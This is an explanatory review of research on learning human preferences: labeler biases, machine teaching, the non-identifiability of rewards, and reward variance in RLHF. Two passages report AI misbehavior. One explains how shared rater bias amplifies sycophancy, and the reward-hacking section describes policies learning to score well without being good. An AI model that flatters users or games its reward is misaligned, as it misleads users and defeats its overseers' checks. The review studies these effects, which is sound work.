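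Sixteen of the people without instructions mentioned testing the learner to decide what to show next. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) proves that watching the learner's guesses doesn't reduce the number of examples needed if the learner's ranking of the possible answers never changes and the teacher already knows that ranking. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants didn't know how their learner worked, so testing could help them find out, though it took time.

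The instructions depend on the learner and the type of rule, not on the particular target, so a developer could write them once without knowing what any labeler prefers.

### Explaining a choice

Most labelers for language models can't choose their examples, but they could say why they prefer one option. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method in which people compare two options overall and feature by feature, then describe which features mattered. The learner assumes that a helpful labeler would have mentioned anything important, so it creates new examples by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the same label. If someone compares two mushrooms that differ in six features and mentions only color and shape, the other four can be swapped in 15 ways, so one labeled comparison becomes 16.

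In the two-attribute example, this can make an uninformative pair useful. Suppose the labeler prefers an answer that is 5 points better on thoroughness and 3 points better on brevity. The learner can infer nothing about θ from the label alone. If the labeler mentions only thoroughness, the learner swaps the brevity scores and infers that the labeler would also give up 3 points on brevity to gain 5 on thoroughness, which rules out every θ below 3/8.

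The inference is correct as long as thoroughness contributed more to the choice than brevity did, even if brevity also mattered. It can fail if the labeler mentions thoroughness because it is easier to notice, or, when there are more than two attributes, if several unmentioned ones together outweigh the mentioned ones.

In simulations with error-free labelers, the method learned mushroom preferences from fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons required, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task where GPT-4 turned people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

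A study with 36 people gave similar results, though the participants labeled according to reward functions the experimenters gave them rather than their own tastes. Those who used the full method did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who compared features without describing what mattered did take longer, even though they had less to do than those using the full method. With only 12 people in each group, these differences in time may be due more to the participants than to the methods.

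Applying the method to chatbot answers would be harder, because nobody can simply swap the tone or toxicity of two texts without changing anything else. The labeler and learner also have to mean the same thing by each feature. In the cooperative game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), a mismatch in what the teacher and learner perceived hurt teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration.

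## Labeler biases and the learner's model of them

A learner can also misread people who aren't trying to teach it, because they have a consistent bias it doesn't expect. Suppose the two-attribute labeler's true weight on thoroughness is θ = 21/32, but the labeler adds 3/16 to that weight when labeling, perhaps because the instructions stressed thoroughness. The labeler then acts as if θ were 27/32 and makes no other errors.

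This labeler is 80% accurate, like the labelers who skimmed the answers. Its only errors are at 11/16, 3/4 and 13/16. A learner that ignores the shift settles on 27/32, which is further from the truth than the guess of 1/2 it might make before seeing any labels.

A learner that knows about the shift subtracts it and gets 21/32. Two comparisons are still enough, one at 13/16 and one at 7/8, even though the first label is wrong. This learner loses information only near the top of the range. Labelers whose true weight is 25/32 or more all choose the more thorough answer at every threshold, so the learner can't tell them apart. Averaged over the sixteen weights, it can still get 3.5 of the four bits.

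### How a shared bias reaches a language model

A reward model absorbs biases that its raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this for biases that depend on raters' working conditions, which can affect many raters alike on the same kinds of prompt. The paper also cites evidence from supervised learning that larger datasets alone do not reliably prevent a model from amplifying a bias.

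Suppose people would be evenly split between two answers, but a bias toward answers that agree with the user makes 60% choose the agreeable one. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started out choosing each answer equally often would then choose the agreeable one about 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a single statistic determines whether the learned reward favors agreement. The statistic measures how labelers lean when only one of two answers agrees with the user.

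### Biases as changes to how people plan

Not every bias is a fixed shift. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many kinds by changing one part at a time of the Bellman update, a standard calculation for planning ahead:

value of a state = maximum over actions of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

The average is over the states an action might lead to, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A rational planner repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, then takes the highest-valued action in each state.

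| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks worse actions |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how reliably actions work |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large amounts and weighs losses differently from gains |
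| Sum | Extremal bias | Judges a sequence by its best moment |
| Discounting | Myopia (two versions) | Neglects distant rewards |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two possible actions per state. Three of the states each carried a reward at one of four levels, which makes 64 possible reward settings. The learner saw up to 30 actions and knew the type and exact strength of the bias. The researchers scored the learner by the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward setting, so lower scores were better.

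They expected a rational demonstrator to be the most informative. With 30 actions, however, every type of bias except prospect bias led to better inference than rational behavior at some strength. Optimism helped most, followed by a misjudgment of control and then by moderate noise. (The best setting for control was one at which the person *underrates* it.)

These comparisons use the best strength for each bias, so they show that some biases can help, not that a typical bias does. Many settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

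### A short-sighted driver

In the most realistic test, a simulated driver merged into a lane between two slower cars. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again. The learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed.

| Planning horizon | Information gained (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 50% |
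| 5 steps | 0.562 | 41% |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.3% |

A nat is about 1.44 bits, and identifying one of four equally likely weights takes 1.386 nats. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The short-sighted drivers merged normally if the weight was low, but left the road to overtake the car in front if it was high. The figures are almost exactly those expected if two of the four weights led to overtaking at horizon 3 and one did at horizon 5.

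Driving off the road to overtake is bad driving, but it reveals how much the driver cares about speed. A robot that only had to drive on this road could copy the driver who plans further ahead. If it will face other roads, it needs to know how much the driver cares about speed, because the same preference might call for a different action there.

Chan and colleagues tried a second method, which searches for the single best-fitting set of weights. At horizon 3, the weights it found were almost perfectly aligned with the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.999), but at horizon 7 the similarity fell to 0.350. This test is weaker evidence, because it covered only one reward setting and the search started from the true weights.

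### Why varied behavior is more informative

If people behave the same way under every possible reward, watching them reveals nothing about which reward is theirs. Chan and colleagues prove two propositions about how much rational and irrational behavior can differ.

For the first, suppose there are four states with two actions each. In every state, one action earns the same whole number of points, from 1 to 16, and the other earns none. A rational person always takes the action that earns points, so the learner gets no information about the number. But there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose one action in each state, so a suitably irrational person could use a different combination for each number and reveal it exactly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived. The learner would have to know which combination stands for which number.

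The second proposition uses ordinary Boltzmann noise and relies on error rates revealing the strength of a preference. If one action earns θ points and the other earns none, a rational person always takes the first, but a noisy person takes it with a probability that is different for every θ.

Learners have to estimate the probabilities from the actions they observe. If β = 1 and θ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, a single action provides only about 0.07 of the two bits needed to identify θ.

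A known bias can also make an uninformative comparison informative. In the two-attribute example, labelers with true weights of 29/32 and 31/32 overweight thoroughness so much that their weight on brevity becomes negative. If one answer is 1 point better on thoroughness and 17 points better on brevity, they reject it, while labelers with true weights of 25/32 and 27/32 accept it. Without the bias, all four would accept it, and the learner would learn nothing from the choice.

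### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that every simulated person was merely noisy, with β = 10. This assumption did far more harm than any difference between biases, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the data.

In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes the person's errors are random concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

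The learner often did much better than the noise model if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong version of myopia, for instance when it assumed that a person discounts the future steeply but the person actually plans a fixed number of steps ahead. An inexact correction also helps the two-attribute learner. If it subtracts 1/8 when the true shift is 3/16, it ends up at 23/32, and its error is a third of what it would be with no correction.

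But correcting for a bias the labeler doesn't have does as much damage as ignoring a real one. If the labeler is unbiased, subtracting 3/16 turns 21/32 into 15/32. The claim that biased people can be better teachers therefore depends on having a good model of the bias. Chan and colleagues tested it only on simulated people. They could not have assigned biases to real people or checked what those people's rewards were.

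### Estimating how reliable people are

A less ambitious approach keeps the noise model and adjusts β to fit the person. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave people a known reward to act on, estimated β from the responses, and then used that estimate when the reward was unknown.

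Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a labeler picks an option that is 2 points worse under the true reward, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 12% under that reward. A learner that assumes β = 5 gives it only 0.005%, so it nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. Assuming too low a β mostly makes the learner slower to commit.

In simulations, fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias but not with optimism. When people were very optimistic or pessimistic, no reward could explain their behavior well under the noise model. When they were very myopic, the noise model fit their behavior well under every reward, and about equally so, so the learner couldn't tell which reward was right.

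In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues adjust β for each label. An AI judge estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias such as anchoring, and the method lowers β as that probability rises.

A 2026 experiment tested this on language models. Each question had three generated labels that favored a biased answer and one that favored the correct answer. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted values.

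The fixed values of β were bound to fail, because changing β for all labels rescales the rewards but leaves the majority's answer ahead. For the correct answer to win, a biased label has to count for less than a third as much as a correct one, which requires a judge that can tell them apart. On the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with the fixed β. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy rose by no more than one point.

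The experimenters also used questions with known answers to tune the method, including 20 per bias to correct the judge when it was consistently wrong, and the biased labels were artificial. The result shows that a learner can discount a bias that someone else has defined and a judge can recognize, but not how to decide what counts as a bias when there are no known answers.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate bias from preference

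Suppose the two-attribute learner has to infer the shift as well as the weight. A labeler with θ = 21/32 who overweights thoroughness by 3/16 gives the same labels as an unbiased labeler with θ = 27/32. A labeler who dislikes both attributes, with weights of −27/32 and −5/32, and always picks the answer they like less would also give the same labels.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behavior. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

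Watching the person in more environments helps when the person is rational, but it doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, without further assumptions, whatever the learner does, there is some reward consistent with the person's behavior under which the learner's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

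Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and find that absurd explanations do well:

- The person has no preferences and just carries out the behavior.
- The person is rewarded for carrying out exactly this behavior and seeks that reward.
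- The person has the opposite of the sensible reward and plans to get as little of it as possible.

The first two explanations need little more than a description of the behavior. The third adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is almost as simple.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann, who offer this only as a conjecture, point out that the sensible explanation has to specify a great deal, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behavior is complex too, and the shortest description of it might be in terms of what people want and how they plan, just as physical laws concisely describe many observations. Even if the claim is wrong, simplicity still can't rule out the third explanation.

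They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that do not come from observing behavior. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

### Learning the bias with a few assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few of these assumptions as possible. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar environments, and either that people are close to rational or that the learner knows what they wanted in some earlier tasks.

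One method trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, then adjusted the rewards until the network reproduced the person's behavior. When some rewards were known, the network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the method then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, the network started as a rational planner, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

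The simulated people included a rational one and five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence, each with and without random noise. The table shows how much of the available reward a robot would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

| How the learner models the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes a noisy rational person | 75% | 85% |
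| Network, learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the bias starting from rationality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes rationality | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the network's imprecise planning hurts more. This holds for the people without noise, for whom an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model did best. For the noisy people, the same calculation did far worse than either network that learned the bias. An exact calculation that also allowed for noise might have beaten both networks, but the table doesn't include one.

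Reward inference depended heavily on the assumption of near-rationality. When Shah and colleagues dropped it and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the network predicted what a rational person would do in new grids more accurately, at 72% instead of 64%. But acting on the rewards it inferred yielded only 3% of the available reward, instead of 88%.

### Intervening to reveal a bias

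In more recent theoretical work, *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether a learner can detect a bias by changing what the person experiences. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with some unknown probability, like slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and a biased user mistakes half of its failures for successes. To this user, it appears to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two users.

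Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, a biased user who is confident that an option is good tends to dismiss its failures. The observer can make the option fail many times in a row and then see what the user picks next. An unbiased user will probably have given up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias will probably choose it again. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures the observer needs to tell the two apart at any desired error rate, provided the user starts out confident enough.

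This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer assumes the user is either unbiased or has this particular bias. The test can also fail for biases that don't depend on belief. For example, if a user overlooks some successes but always recognizes failures, a run of failures looks the same to this user as to an unbiased one. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is still an open question.

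### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also change how people answer instead of changing the learner's model. Until recently, there was little evidence about how people behave in preference-learning studies. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

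Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Most learners use the partial return model, which assumes people prefer the clip that collects more reward. The regret model assumes they prefer the clip with better decisions. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a poor decision. A third model, change in expected return, counts both the reward collected and how promising the vehicle's final position is. It differs from the regret model only when chance affects the outcome.

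All participants first learned the true reward function so that the experimenters could check the results. The experimenters then tried to steer them toward one preference model by displaying the relevant numbers, teaching them to calculate those numbers, or rewording the question. For example, to encourage judgments of partial return, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

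| Intervention | Target model | Did people move toward it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on the same task | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train on the same task | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on a different task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Train on a different task | Regret | No | Yes |
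| Reword the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword the question, task with chance | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reword the question, task with chance | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward, so only training and rewording are practical. Those experiments had just nine or ten people per group, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvement in learned rewards by eye from graphs. The evidence that people can change how they answer is stronger than the evidence that this improves the learned rewards.

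After training, one group of labelers followed the partial return model more closely, but the learner inferred a worse reward from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model, which can leave the reward ambiguous even when people follow it. Getting labelers to fit the learner's assumptions is therefore not enough if the resulting labels can't identify the reward.

In the experiment that switched tasks, untrained people's preferences fit the regret model better than trained people's preferences fit the partial return model. So it may be easier to give the learner a model that suits people than to retrain the people. The choice of model matters less for most current chatbots, because the models make similar predictions when people judge single answers rather than long sequences of actions.

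Chan and colleagues suggest training people in the opposite direction, to act short-sightedly so that their demonstrations reveal more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that people can adopt an unfamiliar rule, which makes this more plausible, but they did not test whether a deliberately biased person teaches better than an unbiased one.

### Choosing among biased labelers

If a learner knows the biases of several labelers, it can choose whom to ask. In the two-attribute example, a learner needs at least 21 answers to learn θ from the labeler who errs at random on one comparison in four. A labeler who overweights thoroughness by 3/16 is about equally accurate when θ = 21/32, but a learner that knows the shift needs at most four of that labeler's answers to learn this weight. A learner that doesn't know the shift should ask the labeler with random errors.

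Labelers with opposite biases can complement each other. The labeler who overweights thoroughness gives identical answers for every true weight from 25/32 up. One who underweights it by 3/16 gives identical answers for every true weight from 7/32 down but distinguishes all the higher ones. A learner that knows both shifts can therefore identify any of the sixteen weights by asking both labelers. If it knows only that the shifts are equal and opposite, it can average the two apparent weights, as long as neither is at the end of the range. For θ = 21/32, the apparent weights are 27/32 and 15/32, which average to 21/32.

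The closest experiment compares types of feedback rather than labelers. Ghosal and colleagues had a simulated robot choose the most informative of three types: demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. When people were equally reliable at all three, demonstrations were the best choice if that reliability (β) was high, and comparisons were best if it was low. An erratic person giving a demonstration can do many uninformative things, while a comparison offers only two options, which the robot can choose so that the answer is informative.

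They also ran a study in which seven people gave demonstrations using controls that sometimes slipped. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, because fixing β at 1 throughout ignored how much better people were at comparisons.

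## Reward models and AI judges as teachers

In RLHF, people teach a reward model with a fixed set of comparisons. The reward model, or an AI judge, then teaches the language model by scoring whatever it writes during training. The language model learns only from differences between the scores of its own answers, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still teach it very little if those scores are close together.

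### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by reward variance. For a given prompt, this is the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers. It depends on the gaps between scores and on which answers the policy tends to write, while accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

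Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers. One is 1 point better on thoroughness and 1 point worse on brevity. If the true weight on thoroughness is θ = 21/32 and the weight on brevity is 1 − θ, the thorough answer is better by 0.31. A reward model that has learned its labelers' bias toward thoroughness uses θ = 27/32 and computes a gap of 0.69. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, training speed is proportional to this gap, so the accurate reward model takes 2.2 times as long to teach the policy to prefer the thorough answer.

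The bias does harm on other prompts. If the thorough answer is 1 point better on thoroughness but 3 points worse on brevity, it is worse overall by 0.375, yet the biased model scores it 0.375 higher. The policy then learns to prefer the thorough answer as fast as it would have learned to prefer the briefer one from an accurate model.

### Why low variance slows training

RLHF usually trains the policy by policy gradient, which makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. When all the likely answers score about the same, each step changes very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

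(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. A small first step would not prove this on its own, because the steps might grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that low variance limits how fast they can grow. The theorem doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast.

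A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be an arbitrarily slow teacher, because its scores can be squeezed into a tiny range without changing their order. A very inaccurate model can teach quickly if it gives one good answer a high score and all the others nearly equal low scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, such a model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy must already write the good answer sometimes, because the bound on training time grows as that answer becomes rarer. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly.

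Different policies can also need different reward models. Suppose X and Y are both good answers, and one policy often writes X but almost never Y, while another does the reverse. If a reward model gives a high score only to X, the first policy's scores have high variance. Nearly all of the second policy's answers get the same low score, so that policy learns very slowly. A reward model that gives a high score only to Y has the opposite effect, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

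Razin and colleagues prove the results about accuracy and about different policies only for tabular policies, which store a separate number for every answer to every prompt. In a real language model, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

### A perfectly accurate model that teaches slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labeled all the comparisons. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was the true reward with its scores made 1,000 times smaller on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct.

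| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
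| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward.

The experimenters rescaled each source's scores to have the same total variance across all prompts and answers, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of that variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. The true reward's share is low, at about a quarter, because most of its variance comes from some prompts getting better answers than others, which doesn't help the policy choose between answers to a given prompt.

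AI judges can have the same weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge's scores can agree well with a reference overall but still be poor at identifying the best of several answers to one prompt. The paper tests judges only on choosing among finished answers, and suggests by analogy that RLHF would have the same problem.

The test with the shrunken reward is somewhat artificial, since it removes nearly all the signal from half of the prompts. It confirms that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that real reward models often fail this way.

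### How well variance predicts improvement

Razin and colleagues also calculated how strongly each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations are based on six reward models, one of which the experimenters built to be accurate and slow. Because there are so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98. In four similar experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. Combining variance with accuracy gave a higher correlation in all four, from 0.29 to 0.89.

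A short calculation shows why the two work better together. If the penalty β for drifting from the starting model is large, so that the policy changes only a little, the gain in true reward is approximately

(1/β) × correlation × spread of the true reward × spread of the reward model's scores

Both spreads are standard deviations over the starting policy's answers, and the correlation is between the true reward and the reward model's scores on those answers. To be useful, the scores must correlate with the true reward and vary enough to have an effect.

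The product of a correlation and two standard deviations is a covariance, which also predicts other changes in a policy. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) changed how much a reward model valued particular features of a response, then used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to predict how often the trained policy would show that feature. The predictions had the right direction for all 20 stable changes and explained 82% of the policy's change after 200 training steps, compared with 50% for a predictor that assumed the reward model adds up the values of the features. On three real upgrades of the reward model, the covariance method explained 66%.

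### Different reward models for different policies

Razin and colleagues trained six small language models with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward and each reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of how accurately reward models rank answers. "SFT" marks language models that Razin and colleagues had first trained to imitate good answers, and "Instruct" marks chat models released by Meta.

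| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
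| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model differed between policies, but the benchmark was still of some use. Its top scorer was the best for four of the six policies, although the differences in the last row of the table are within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was the best for only one.

Variance did not reliably predict the true gain here either. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for Pythia-1B but produced the largest gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose more during training than any other reward model's. Yet it produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies, presumably because it was only 64–68% accurate on their answers, while the others were 70–76% accurate.

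A reward model's effectiveness also depends on the training algorithm. Most of these experiments used RLOO, comparing the scores of two answers to each prompt. When Razin and colleagues repeated the Pythia-1B test with GRPO, another policy gradient method, the gain from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.148 to 0.067, and that reward model dropped from third place to last.

### Reward hacking

The advantage of an inaccurate teacher with high variance may not last. With enough training, the policy can learn to write answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As they optimized a policy against a smaller reward model, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

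Razin and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they trained on learned reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner than when they trained on it directly, and sometimes it fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. The worst teachers were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own, and they tended to cause reward hacking.

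An error in a reward model's scores can start out harmless and become harmful as training continues. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove that wrong scores for answers the policy hardly ever writes have almost no effect at first. But the guarantee holds only if the probability of those answers is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

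Reward variance matters less if the policy doesn't change. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark for reward models and found that accuracy on it correlates strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling. For PPO, a widely used training algorithm, accuracy was useful but not enough. The trained policy could turn out much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages of base models. This may be because a reward model from the same lineage is better at telling apart the kinds of answers the policy writes.

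### Errors that speed up learning

Some reward errors help a policy learn. Shang and colleagues consider a policy that often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one. Because policy gradient favors answers that are already common, the mediocre answer can crowd out the best one before the policy has learned to write it. An error that scores the mediocre answer too low can help prevent this.

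Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and makes up 1% of what the policy writes. A mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8 makes up 92%, and a bad one with a reward of −1 makes up the other 7%. Training on these rewards mostly replaces the bad answer with the mediocre one, and the best answer at first becomes even rarer. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight toward the best answer. A simple tabular policy gets there more than 100 times sooner than it would with the correct rewards.

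The initial variance would suggest the opposite, since it is 0.21 with the correct rewards and only 0.04 with the wrong score. But with the correct rewards, the variance collapses during training once nearly every answer is the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, however, learning one also makes the other more likely, so learning the mediocre answer first can help the model reach the best one.

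Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response, where one instruction might be to start with a verb. When the model was already much better at following one of them, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. If the two instructions were about equally hard, either reward usually worked. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

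Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual measure of accuracy to ignore mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average, since training rarely makes those answers more common. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so choosing a reward model still requires trying it on the policy.

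### Increasing the variance

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't help much, because it also amplifies the noise from estimating each training step with a few sampled answers. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change their results. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores within each group of answers while preserving their average and order.

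A wider spread in rewards is useful only between answers that differ in quality. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Large gaps among the right answers would teach the policy arbitrary preferences, such as red over green.

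Something similar happens when developers optimize a language model's instructions instead of its weights. *p1* (2026) separates the variance caused by different instructions from variance caused by sampling different responses. On ten problems from the AIME mathematics exam, the improvement from optimizing on a single problem rose linearly with the variance between instructions. Optimizing on the larger AIME dataset brought no improvement, but optimizing on one problem with enough variance between instructions did.

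### Whether stronger models teach better

A less capable AI model can be a more accurate judge. In mid-2025, the top model on RewardBench 2 was Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialized reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, two of the leading general models at the time, scored 79.5 and 76.5 as judges. Much stronger general models have come out since, so the ranking is out of date, but it shows that specialized training can make up for size.

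A more accurate judge isn't necessarily a better teacher either. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's labels worked no better than always preferring the larger model's answer. A judge that scores answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5 may also give the same score to all of a policy's answers to a prompt. The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, even if the scores are reasonable.

The same is true of models that write examples for others to imitate. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that larger models do not always produce better training answers than smaller ones from the same family. It attributes this to poor compatibility between the teacher and the model being trained. A measure that adjusts answer quality for compatibility was better than earlier measures at predicting which teachers would be effective.

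### A teacher that makes educated guesses

A teacher that is always right can be worse than one that often makes mistakes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by training language models to work out users' preferences. The models were meant to learn a way of learning preferences, not one particular preference.

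In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which one the user chose. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 simulated users had different preferences about these features. After each round, the experimenters tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

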